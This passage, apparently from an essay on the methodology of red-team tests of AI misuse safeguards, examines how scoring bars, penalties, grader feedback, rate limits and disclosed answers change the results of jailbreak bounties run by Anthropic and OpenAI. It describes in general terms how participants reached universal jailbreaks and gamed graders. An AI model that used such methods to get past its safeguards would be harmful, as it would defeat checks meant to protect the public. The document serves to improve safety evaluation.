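The scoring rule can change a red teamer's result even when the safeguards stay the same. Suppose she finds a strategy that gets the system to answer questions 1 to 7 out of ten, and a week later finds another that gets it to answer questions 6 to 10. If the organisers require all ten answers from one strategy, she has failed. If they require more than six, she succeeded in the first week. If they count answers across strategies, she had seven in the first week and all ten in the second.

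The bounty programme shows the same effect with real data. No report met the bar of ten answers that Sharma and colleagues had set. A later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calls an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions. For ten questions, that would be seven or more, and nine reports reached that number at half the baseline. The programme therefore produced either no successes or nine, depending on the bar. Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports, because people can combine jailbreaks. When they required detail equal to the baseline, the best participant had six answers and the best single report had five.

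Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that the organisers had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He argued on the day Anthropic announced the results that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues chose the bar because they were worried about non-experts. They argue that a model gives a non-expert significant help only if three conditions hold. The information has to be reliably accurate, since a non-expert can't check it. The model has to help with the vast majority of the person's questions, and its answers have to be detailed and specific. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, while a partial one leaves the non-expert without enough help on parts of the project.

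This argument is convincing if the misuser is a beginner who needs everything from the model, but much weaker if they already know most of the steps. An experienced potter who lacks only the firing schedule for a glaze needs one answer, and a partial jailbreak that provides it is a complete success for her. Willison's objection is therefore stronger the more expertise the organisers assume the misuser has. Anthropic did account for partial success in the bounty programme by scaling payments to the number of questions answered and publishing how many each report had answered, though readers who look only at the headline all-or-nothing result will miss this.

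Payment rules can hide partial failures even more thoroughly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's later tests raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions. This directs effort towards the most dangerous result, but it gives a red teamer whose jailbreak works on three questions less reason to report it.

The organisers also have to define what counts as a single strategy, since red teamers usually adapt their prompts to each question. In the public demo, Anthropic counted one of the four successes as universal and another as borderline. The borderline participant made substantial changes for some questions and fed the model parts of the answer on the last question. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions but did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. To a misuser who already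 has all eight answers, the distinction matters only because a strategy that needs reworking for every question takes longer to apply to new ones.

Graders face a similar decision when the fault lies outside the safeguards being tested. One report in the bounty programme seemed at first to have answered every question. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a deployment error that let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged the output, and they did not count it as a universal jailbreak. That is a fair way to score the classifier, but a misuser could have exploited the same error. Organisers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting results for both the classifier and the whole system.

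Graders can also count serious attacks and divide by the number of attempts, instead of using a single bar. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries. The older system had 13 in 695,000 queries, a rate of 0.019, and the final system had one in 198,000, a rate of 0.005. A rate adjusts for the different amounts of testing the two systems received, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone reached eight out of eight.

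However, one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate reliably. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If they occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none is about 12%, so luck could explain the apparent improvement. By then the organisers had also replaced four of the eight questions and given red teamers some earlier questions, with their rubrics, for practice, so the two rates come from tests that were not quite the same.

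## Unknown answers, with a penalty for wrong submissions

In the blind set-up with penalties, the penalty for each wrong submission represents a misuser's setback. Clymer and colleagues do not say how large it should be, or whether red teamers should lose time, money or something else.

The paper calls this set-up the most realistic of the three because red teamers, like a misuser, have to decide whether to trust an answer before they use it. It is also the least conservative, because it removes the margin of safety that feedback without a penalty provides. Some margin remains because the red teamers are more skilled than a novice and can take the questions in any order, whereas a real project would dictate the order. The penalty has little effect on red teamers who already know the answers.

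### When a red teamer should submit

Suppose a red teamer has an answer and believes it has a probability q of being right. A correct submission is worth b to them, a wrong one costs c, and holding the answer back is worth nothing. The average gain from submitting is

q × b − (1 − q) × c

Submitting an answer has a positive expected score when q, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than c / (b + c), where b is the reward for a right answer and c is the penalty for a wrong one. If b is 1 and c is 4, the threshold is 4/5, so the red teamer should submit only when more than 80% sure. If c is 0, the threshold is 0 and every guess is worth submitting.

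*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper on scoring models so that they admit uncertainty, uses the same rule to calculate the penalty from a chosen confidence threshold. An organiser who wants people to answer only when their confidence is above t should give 1 point for a correct answer and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong one. The penalty is 4 points for a threshold of 0.8 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. The paper recommends stating the threshold in the instructions. That seems good advice for a red team too, because people who had to work out the threshold themselves might each use a different one.

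### Expected time per correct answer

Suppose the potter needs half an hour to get a candidate answer past the safeguards, and a quarter of the candidates are right. She tests each one on a small tile and loses eight hours if it fails. If it succeeds she loses nothing, because she would have had to fire a tile anyway. (These numbers, like the others in the pottery examples below, are invented.)

Call the time to get one candidate g, its chance of being right p, and the set-back s. On average she needs 1/p tries, of which (1 − p)/p fail, so

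Expected time per correct answer = g/p + s(1 − p)/p

Her four tries take 2 hours and her three failures add 24, for a total of 26 hours. If wrong answers carry no penalty, s is zero and the expected time is 2 hours. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but including the set-back in the scoring makes the result 13 times as large.

Researchers who compare optimisation software use the same formula for a program that restarts whenever it fails. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) gives the expected time as the length of a successful run plus (1 − p)/p times the length of a failed one. Here a success takes g and a failure takes g + s, which gives the expression above. *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025) uses the shorter form, time per run divided by success rate, which applies when failures take about as long as successes, as in a test without penalties.

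Organisers can estimate the expected time without knowing p. Hansen and colleagues add up the time spent in all runs and divide by the number of successes. If a red team spent 260 hours, including penalties, and got ten correct answers, the estimate is 26 hours per correct answer. The method gives no estimate if there are no successes, and a poor one if there are few. Hansen and colleagues note that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none at the usual 5% level.

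The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same chance of success. A red teamer who learns from mistakes will do better, while one whose model keeps repeating the same error will do worse. The expected time also depends on how much the chance of success varies between questions. Suppose half the questions have a 45% chance of a right answer per try and the other half have 5%. The average chance is still 25%, but the expected time is about 11 hours for the easier questions and 162 for the harder ones, or about 86 hours on average. The harder questions account for most of that average, a problem Hansen and colleagues also warn about, so organisers should calculate the time for each question separately.

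Even if the tries are independent, 26 hours is only an average. A quarter of red teamers would succeed on the first try, while one in ten would still have no correct answer after eight tries and 68 hours.

A penalty also changes how red teamers spend their time. Suppose the potter can check a candidate answer against a ceramics textbook in an hour. The check never rules out a right answer, and it rules out two-thirds of the wrong ones.

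| Set-back per wrong answer (hours) | Expected time if she tests every candidate (hours) | Expected time if she checks first (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 26 | 14 |
| 16 | 50 | 22 |

Checking an answer saves time only if submitting a wrong one causes a setback of more than two hours. A realistic penalty therefore gives red teamers a reason to check their answers, as a misuser would, which they lack if they can submit freely. If red teamers are better at checking than a novice, the test will understate the novice's effort, which is the safer error.

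### Setting the penalty

Threat-model experts seem the right people to estimate the set-back. Clymer and colleagues already rely on them to estimate how long misusers will persist and how their chance of success grows with time. The experts would need a separate figure for each question, because the potter might lose only an afternoon to a wrong answer about where to buy clay, while a wrong firing schedule could ruin a whole load of pots. They would also need to consider what else she can do in the meantime. If she can work on other steps while the kiln cools, a failed two-day firing sets her back by less than two days. If she can test three glaze recipes in one firing, three wrong recipes set her back by only one firing.

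*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a penalty would ideally reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The organisers of a red team test can estimate the harm better because they have already chosen a project and a type of misuser. Their estimate will still be rough, and it has a large effect on the result. In the example without checking, 24 of the 26 hours come from the set-back, and each additional hour of set-back adds three hours to the result. Organisers should therefore publish g, p and s separately, so that readers who disagree with s can substitute their own figure. The new result would only be approximate, since a different penalty might have changed how carefully red teamers checked their answers.

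If the penalty is too low, red teamers guess more than a misuser would, and the test understates the barrier. A penalty that is too high is more dangerous because red teamers withhold correct answers, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

Organisers who score in points can easily make this mistake. When the potter can't check an answer, using a right one saves her the 26 hours she would expect to spend starting again without it, and using a wrong one loses her eight. She should therefore use any answer whose chance of being right is above 8 / (26 + 8), or about 24%. Suppose the organisers give one point for a right answer and deduct four for a wrong one. A red teamer should then submit only answers that are more than 80% likely to be right. A red teamer with ten answers, each 60% likely to be right, would submit none and score zero, although the potter would use all ten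 and about six would work.

The organisers also have to decide how to penalise wrong submissions. They could add hours to the red teamer's recorded time, as Clymer and colleagues propose for account bans. The result is then still measured in hours, but the penalty deters guessing only if pay depends on recorded time. Fines deter guessing more directly. However, organisers can usually take a fine only out of a person's winnings, so someone who has won nothing loses nothing by guessing wrong.

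Limiting the number of attempts is easy to enforce but hides information. With two attempts and a 25% chance of success on each, 56% of red teamers fail. More than half of those would have succeeded with three more tries, but the results would show only the failure.

Wrong answers also need to be scored differently from incomplete ones. If the model leaves out the cooling rate, the potter can notice and ask again, which takes minutes, but a false rate ruins her pots. The rubrics that Sharma and colleagues used record only whether each point is present, so an incomplete answer and a false one can get the same score. A test with penalties needs a grader that can recognise false statements.

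The penalty also makes the grader's mistakes matter more, because red teamers will account for them when deciding whether to submit. Suppose the grader rejects one in ten correct answers. A red teamer who is 85% sure of an answer then has only a 76.5% chance of getting credit for it. If the penalty makes submitting worthwhile only above an 80% chance of credit, the red teamer won't submit the answer.

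### Evidence from examinations

Nobody appears to have published a study of how penalties affect red teamers, but many examinations have charged for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study at a Portuguese medical school, gives the usual rule as

S = C − W/D

where S is the score, C the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and D the number of wrong options per question. On a question with four options, a mistake costs a third of a point. The bar is then 25%, exactly the chance of a blind guess. Candidates who want the highest expected score therefore never lose by answering, as *To Guess or Not to Guess* shows.

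Many candidates still leave blanks. According to the Portuguese study, students usually answer close to 100% of the questions when wrong answers carry no penalty. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* studies medical exams in which students can mark that they don't know. It explains that when wrong answers are penalized, risk-averse students tend to choose this option even when they partly know the answer, while students more willing to take risks attempt more questions.

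Akyol, Key and Krishna studied this trade-off in *Hit or Miss?*, using data from the Turkish university entrance exam. Women and high-ability students were significantly more risk-averse, but this had only a small effect on their scores. Penalties also made the exam considerably more accurate, so they see a case for keeping them. *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* reaches a similar conclusion from simulations. The best penalty was relatively high because the measurement error it prevented outweighed the bias it caused against cautious people.

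These findings support penalizing wrong submissions, but not very heavily. The usual exam penalty on a four-option question is a third of a point, compared with four points in the example above, so caution could have a much larger effect in a red team test. An exam compares candidates, and a small bias against some of them may be acceptable, but a red team test should find out how much a capable person can extract. If the most capable red teamers are also the most cautious, as in the Turkish data, the penalty will suppress the results that matter most.

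Some exams give points for blank answers instead of deducting points for wrong ones. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* (Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal) shows that the two rules are equivalent only for people who are neutral towards risk. In a red team test, rewarding blanks would have the further drawback of giving points to people who submit nothing. A better remedy might be to have red teamers record every answer they hold back and their confidence in it. The organisers could grade these answers after the test, without penalising mistakes, and report how many were correct.

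### Errors the misuser never notices

The set-back formula assumes that the misuser discovers each mistake and tries again, but a novice may discover a mistake late or not at all. Suppose the potter's project has ten steps of two days each, and each answer she gets has a 90% chance of being right. If she discovers a wrong answer as soon as she finishes the step, she repeats only that step and needs about 22 days on average. If she can judge only the finished pot and has to start again with ten new answers each time it fails, she needs about 57 days on average. If she never notices a mistake, she stops after 20 days with a 65% chance that the pot is useless.

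In the last case, the protection comes from the chance that the project fails, which a measure in hours doesn't capture. A fixed penalty doesn't represent this well if red teamers get a verdict after each submission, because they learn that an answer was wrong as soon as they are penalised for it. Organisers could instead accept one final answer to each question, withhold all verdicts until the end, and measure the chance of answering every question correctly within a given time.

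A developer should still be wary of relying on a misuser to miss errors. The misuser could ask a second AI model to check an answer, or find someone who knows the field. Assuming that the misuser notices every error is the more conservative choice.

### Use in published tests

No developer appears to have published a safeguard test that used this set-up. The closest is Anthropic's bounty programme, where a wrong answer carried no fine but, for most of the programme, used up one of the two attempts allowed per report. This penalty was limited because participants could file more than one report. Sharma and colleagues call the feedback before the second attempt conservative, and Clymer and colleagues cite the programme as an example of the set-up without penalties.

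Anthropic's later tests seem to have moved further from penalties. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions no penalty for wrong submissions, and it reports that the practice questions and rubrics improved the quality of red teamers' submissions. This practice teaches red teamers what a passing answer looks like, which a misuser would have to find out by trial and error. This approach makes sense if the main aim is to find and fix weaknesses, because a developer then wants to see every attack that might work, and a penalty would discourage red teamers from reporting the doubtful ones.

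## Unknown answers, with free submissions and a rate limit

Clymer and colleagues chose the blind set-up without penalties for their safety case. After a wrong submission, a red teamer only has to wait briefly, because the organisers accept one submission every five minutes. A red teamer picks any question from the list and submits the relevant parts of the protected model's replies, which may come from several conversations. The grader returns a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the submission is as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer. The red teamer can revise and resubmit until the score is high enough, and then moves on to another question.

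### What the grader's verdict gives away

A red teamer who gets three conflicting answers from a model can submit them to the grader to learn which one is right, but a misuser has to find out without a grader. In the pottery example with test tiles, the grader's verdicts cut the time per correct answer from 26 hours to two, because a wrong answer no longer takes up eight hours.

A pass also helps with the remaining questions. Some jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy much more than others, and a novice can't easily tell which. A red teamer whose answer passes learns that the prompting strategy behind it can produce accurate answers, and can try it on the next question. The red teamer also knows to stop after a pass, whereas the potter might spend days double-checking a correct answer.

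The test is conservative because a misuser gets none of this help, but how conservative it is depends on the subject. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula can test it in seconds, so a grader would save them almost no time, and a red team's hours would be close to a real user's. Computer code is often quick to test too, unlike the glaze. A developer that tests its safeguards against both biological and cyber misuse therefore shouldn't assume that free feedback makes the test equally conservative for both.

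The developer also can't recover the realistic result afterwards by adding eight hours for each wrong submission. Red teamers with free submissions will enter answers that nobody would fire a kiln to test, so the corrected figure would overstate the barrier.

### What a five-minute limit does

Clymer and colleagues include the limit to stop red teamers from gaming the test. Without it, someone could write a script that submits hundreds of variations until one passes. Five minutes allows 12 submissions an hour. If each guess has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n guesses passes is

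1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 11% after one hour and 62% after eight. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the wait. (The 1% is invented.)

| Wait between submissions | Submissions in eight hours | Chance of a pass after one hour | Chance of a pass after eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 45% | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 11% | 62% |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 2% | 15% |
| 1 day | 1 | 1% | 1% |

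A five-minute limit slows guessing but doesn't prevent it. If 20 red teamers spent a working day guessing at one question, about 12 would pass. The limit doesn't delay anyone who takes longer than five minutes to produce a new answer, such as the potter, who needs half an hour. A sensible limit is therefore a little shorter than the time it takes to produce a new answer.

The same formula applies to the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, and its mistakes are independent, a persistent red teamer has a 62% chance of an undeserved pass within eight hours. In practice, the mistakes are less independent than that, because a grader that has rejected an answer will usually reject a close copy. Even so, a pass on the third submission is better evidence of a weakness in the safeguards than a pass on the ninety-sixth. Organisers should record how many failures came before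 each pass and have an expert read the answers that passed after many failures.

Organisers also need to specify whether the limit covers all of a person's submissions together or each question separately. Clymer and colleagues leave this open. On a test with ten questions and the same 1% chance per guess, passing every question takes 1,000 guesses on average, or about 83 hours, if the limit covers all submissions together. If the person may submit one answer to each question every five minutes, they can guess at all ten in parallel and finish in about 24 hours on average.

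Even with a limit on submissions, a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could submit answers to all ten questions within 45 minutes. Clymer and colleagues expect a misuser to go more slowly, because acting on each answer takes time. Meanwhile, the developer could detect the jailbreak and retrain the safeguards against it. In deployment, their hypothetical developer retrains every 24 hours. During the test, it also retrains whenever a red teamer has obtained three answers, which is the most that experts think a novice could use in a day.

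The rule of three answers depends on the misuser asking questions only as they come up. A potter who knows all ten questions in advance could ask them in one afternoon and use the answers over the following weeks. Retraining the next morning would come too late, so the test would overstate the barrier she faces. The rule is easier to defend if later questions depend on how earlier steps turned out.

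### Scores, verdicts and retries

How much feedback helps depends on how detailed it is. In an invented example, an answer about a glaze passes only if it gets four settings right, and the model suggests four plausible values for each, making 256 combinations. To isolate the effect of feedback, we assume the red teamer can get the model to state any combination immediately and may submit one every five minutes.

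| Feedback | Submissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A score that counts the correct settings | At most 13 | Passes within an hour |
| Pass or fail | 128.5 on average | Passes after 10.6 hours on average |
| Pass or fail, with one retry | At most 2 | Passes in 0.8% of cases |

With a score, the red teamer can change one setting at a time and keep each change that raises the score. With only a pass or fail, a combination with three correct settings looks no better than one with none. Real red teamers would usually start from a better first answer, which would narrow the gap but probably not change the ranking.

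Clymer and colleagues would tell red teamers their scores, which is the most conservative choice in the table. Organisers also need scores for their own analysis, because a score of 0.45 against a pass mark of 0.5 is a warning they would miss if they recorded only a fail. Organisers who don't want to reveal scores can still record them and show red teamers only the verdict, as Anthropic did in its first bounty programme.

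### Anthropic's first bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws in a system. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications by mid-August 2024 and promised participants detailed instructions and feedback. Anthropic ran the programme with HackerOne, which manages bug bounties. Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, after a language model had rated most applicants for effort, skill and ethics. They count 183 participants as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked.

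Participants received the ten questions and a description of how the safeguards worked. HackerOne's staff ran the automated grader. Before participants used their one revision, the staff told them which answers had passed, but not how close the others had come.

No report answered all ten questions, but Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Almost $3,000 of that was for answering surveys about hours worked, and the rest was for partial successes.

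Participants got much less feedback than Clymer and colleagues propose. With one retry each, 113 reports allow at most 226 rounds of grading, or about one round for every 21 of the estimated 4,720 hours of work. A red teamer limited to one submission every five minutes could get about 250 verdicts in 21 hours. The difference is large even though each round in the bounty could cover all ten questions. Like the set-up Clymer and colleagues propose, the programme had no fines, but participants could not submit as freely.

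The safeguards were also unusually strict. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first, and the system refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The bounty shows that a developer can build safeguards that withstand this much effort, but a product that refused so many requests would be of little use.

### The public demo

Anthropic's week-long public demo in February 2025 used a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and arranged its eight questions as levels. Users submitted each answer to an automated grader and saw the verdict at once, without waiting for someone to process a report. They could also run the grader again on the same answer.

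Anthropic reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and that four people did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demo had closed after five days, it would have recorded no successes against the same safeguards. On the third day, Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all the levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later decided to reward the other two finishers as well, bringing the total to $55,000.

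The demo drew 13,960 people, who spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it. Anthropic's main figures cover only the 339 who passed at least one level, because the company wanted to know how well the system resisted experienced jailbreakers. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours, or 11 hours each. About 1.2% of them finished, compared with 0.03% of everyone who tried.

Passing a level is a poor test of experience, though, because it is also part of the result. Skilled people who fail the first level aren't counted, which makes the remaining group look more successful. The first bounty's definition of an active participant avoids this problem because it depends on how much people tried, not whether they succeeded.

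The levels also make it hard to compare questions. All 339 counted participants passed the first question and four passed the eighth, which suggests that they had to take the questions in order. If so, few people passed the eighth question partly because few reached it. Clymer and colleagues would let red teamers start with whichever questions look easiest, which shows more of what each person can extract.

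Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier than real misuse. With a live grader, participants didn't have to test an answer by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could look for weaknesses in a fixed system. In normal use, the company could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the safeguards when someone found a weakness.

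Both reasons are sound, but we can't tell from them how much easier the demo was. Comparing it with the first bounty doesn't settle this either. Bounty participants, who had one retry, found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, while demo participants, who had a live grader, found one in about 3,700. But the demo also covered only chemical weapons, had eight questions instead of ten, and seems to have used newer classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests. Any of these changes could explain the different results.

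An experiment could separate the effects by randomly assigning red teamers to a live score, a live verdict or a single retry, giving them all the same safeguards and questions, and comparing the hours they needed. Nobody appears to have published one.

A live grader also creates a problem if its verdict on the same text varies between runs. Suppose an answer just below the pass mark has a 10% chance of passing on each run. A user who runs the grader ten times then has a 65% chance of at least one pass without improving the answer. Organisers can prevent this by storing the first verdict on each text and returning it whenever someone resubmits that text. They would need an exception for when the grader refuses to give a verdict, as it sometimes did in the demo.

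### Where the five-minute limit comes from

Clymer and colleagues describe free submissions with a five-minute rate limit and say that a recent Anthropic bounty took this approach. It is unclear which programme they mean, or whether any Anthropic programme had such a limit. Sharma and colleagues describe one retry per report and no waiting time in the first bounty.

The demo seems a better match because its users could submit repeatedly and got an immediate verdict. But Anthropic's account of it mentions no limit on submissions and refers readers to HackerOne for the full prize conditions, which do not appear to be public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* covers the levels, prizes and winners but also mentions no limit.

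Clymer and colleagues may have added the limit themselves, and meant only that Anthropic didn't penalise wrong answers. Or they may know of rules that Anthropic never published. Three of the six work at the AI Security Institute, which red-teamed other prototypes of the same safeguards. A five-minute interval appears in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but only as a unit for estimating working hours from usage logs.

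The limit might not have made much difference in the demo. The 339 counted participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model in a combined 3,700 hours or so, which is roughly 81 chats an hour. A five-minute limit would have let them submit an answer after about every seventh chat. It would have slowed only those who submitted more often, who were the most likely to be guessing.

### Anthropic's later tests

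*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, covers red teaming of four versions of the safeguards, with top rewards from $25,000 to $35,000. No one got passing answers to all eight questions from the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The table shows the attacks that got answers to more than five.

| Safeguards | Queries by the red team | Attacks that answered more than five questions | Time to find them |
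|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's messages and the model's replies | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads messages and replies together | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| A cheap first check, followed by a fuller one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
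| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

The times come from the people who succeeded, so they leave out everyone who worked as long or longer and found nothing. They also cover different kinds of success. The 100 hours, for example, is one person's time for a complete set of answers, while the 30 hours is one person's time for an incomplete set. Ranking the four systems by these times would put the final version near the bottom, although it had the fewest successful attacks per query.

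Nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped people would find, even when its scoring rules are conservative.

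*Constitutional Classifiers++* does not specify any rules for retries or waiting times. The practice questions and rubrics in the later rounds were also a kind of feedback.

In 2025 Anthropic opened another bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, to test classifiers it had not yet released. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the rules of the company's permanent programme. Accepted participants get a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the current safeguards, and they can report jailbreaks at any time. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

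The page does not explain what feedback participants get on a failed report or whether they may revise it. Participants couldn't disclose this themselves, because they sign an agreement not to reveal the questions, the safeguards or almost anything else about the programme. Secrecy about the questions protects the test, but Anthropic could publish its feedback and retry rules without helping anyone get past the safeguards.

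### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests since 2025. Its *Bio bug bounty* covered ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The contest had ten questions about biology and chemistry and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. The winner had to get all ten answers with one prompt in a new conversation with no preparation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000.

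OpenAI changed the rules for later models. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* kept the ten questions and the prizes but added a rule that the prompt must not trigger OpenAI's moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and covered only the version of the model in Codex Desktop, an application for programmers. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made this contest a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the top reward to $50,000 for both models.

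These contests define success more narrowly than Anthropic's demo did. A person who gets every answer by adapting the prompt to each question has not met OpenAI's main target, although this method would serve a misuser just as well. The condition about moderation is more realistic, because a misuser would also want to avoid a ban. Clymer and colleagues would instead add time to a red teamer's record for each ban, so a success that led to bans would still count but would be recorded as taking longer.

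Changing the number of questions also makes the contests hard to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt had an independent 80% chance of working on each question. It would work on all ten in 11% of cases and on all five in 33%. (In practice, a prompt that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.) Working on all five questions is therefore weaker evidence of a universal jailbreak than working on all ten.

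Most of the rules on feedback remain unclear, for OpenAI's contests and for some of Anthropic's.

| Programme | Questions | Top reward | Feedback | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty | 10 | $15,000 | Which answers passed | One per report, for most of the programme |
| Anthropic, public demo (2025) | 8 | $20,000 | Immediate verdict | Yes, with any limit unclear |
| Anthropic, tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 8 | $25,000 to $35,000 | Unclear, but practice rubrics in later rounds | Unclear |
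| Anthropic, permanent programme (2026) | Unclear | $35,000 | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (2025) | 10 | $25,000 | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | 10 | $25,000 | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, permanent programme from GPT-5.6 (2026) | Unclear | $50,000 | Unclear | Unclear |

Without knowing these rules, an outsider can't tell how much to conclude from an unclaimed prize. If participants had a live grader and could submit all day, the prize going unclaimed is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to get past. If they had one attempt and no verdict, some may have needed only one correction to win.

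## Telling the red team the answer in advance

In the most conservative set-up that Clymer and colleagues describe, red teamers get the correct answer along with each target question and have to make the protected model produce it. This is also the least realistic set-up, since a real misuser wouldn't already have the answer. If a red team that knows the answers still can't get them out of the model, the developer has strong evidence that the safeguards work. Success is harder to interpret, because it shows that the model can produce the right answer despite its safeguards, but not that a novice could tell that answer from the wrong ones.

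One argument for making the red team's task easier is that a test is short. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends giving red teams extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. Knowing the answer is an unusual advantage, though, because a misuser couldn't get it beforehand by working harder to evade safeguards.

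### What knowing the answer is worth

In the pottery example, an answer takes half an hour to get and has a 25% chance of being right, so a red teamer who can submit freely needs two hours on average per correct answer. If an answer is wrong, the grader's score doesn't show which part to fix. But a red teamer who already knows the correct answer can see at once that, say, the firing temperature is 100 degrees too low, and ask the model about only that.

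Suppose this doubles the chance that a candidate is right to 50%. The time per correct answer falls to 0.5 / 0.5, or one hour. The same safeguards therefore measure 26 hours when wrong answers carry the potter's eight-hour set-back, two hours with free submissions and one hour with a disclosed target. (All these numbers are invented.)

The gain depends on how often the model is wrong. If 90% of candidates were right, perfect correction would save about three minutes per answer. If only 5% were right, it could cut the time per answer from ten hours to half an hour. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, which suggests that disclosure will make less difference as models improve.

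Disclosure also removes the advantage that some red teamers have in both blind set-ups because they already know the answers. Suppose a quarter of the red team already know the potter's answers. They need one hour per answer and the others need two, for an average of 1.75 hours. If three-quarters know the answers by the next round, the average falls to 1.25 hours, and the safeguards seem to have weakened although nobody changed them. With a disclosed target, everyone has the answers in both rounds and the average stays at one hour, though red teamers may still differ in how well they understand ceramics.

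### Why submission limits matter little

A five-minute wait between submissions slows down people who are guessing, but a red teamer with the answer doesn't need to guess. In the earlier example of an answer with four settings, a red teamer who saw a score after every attempt needed up to 13 submissions. One who knows the settings can keep questioning the model until its answer has all four right, and then submit once. Clymer and colleagues therefore expect restrictions on submissions to make little difference. A penalty for wrong submissions would have little effect for the same reason.

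The organisers should still allow a few retries in case the grader makes a mistake. If the grader wrongly rejects one good answer in ten, allowing only one attempt loses 10% of the red team's successes, and allowing two loses 1% if the errors are independent. The organisers also need to measure effort by the time spent with the model, because the number of submissions no longer reflects it.

### Answers copied from the prompt

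The weakness unique to this set-up is that a red teamer can put the answer in the prompt and have the model repeat it. The submission would match the rubric perfectly even though the model contributed nothing. Clymer and colleagues want organisers to detect and disallow this strategy, but they don't explain how.

In the February 2025 demo, one participant fed in parts of the answer to pass the last question, even though the organisers had not disclosed the answers. Partly for this reason, Anthropic judged the participant's jailbreak to be only borderline universal.

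The demo's grader passed the protected model's output if it shared enough detail with the output of a model without safeguards. Anthropic's description doesn't mention any comparison with the prompt. A grader that doesn't make that comparison gives the same credit for a detail whether the model or the participant supplied it.

Anthropic doesn't disclose where the participant got those parts of the answer, so readers can't judge whether the borderline verdict was fair. If they came from a textbook or the participant's own expertise, a novice might not have been able to supply them. If they came from earlier conversations with the protected model, a novice could have collected them the same way.

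Researchers who study whether models memorise their training data face the same problem, because they also start with the text they want the model to produce. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 newer entries that it could not have memorised. It repeated 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. A researcher who had tested only the first group might have taken this copying as evidence of memorisation.

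Simple rules don't reliably exclude copying. A ban on asking the model to repeat a text doesn't cover a request to convert it to lower case. Deleting phrases that appear in both the prompt and the output works better, but Cooper and colleagues point out that a model can rebuild short phrases from words scattered through a prompt.

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed counting a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can elicit it. Cooper and colleagues slightly relaxed the test for success, then met this standard with a quotation from 2026 that their older model had never seen. The quotation had 23 tokens (words or parts of words) and the prompt had 22, many of them taken from the quotation.

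They suggest that a penalty for reused tokens could help:

Adjusted ratio = length of text / (length of prompt + λ × number of reused tokens)

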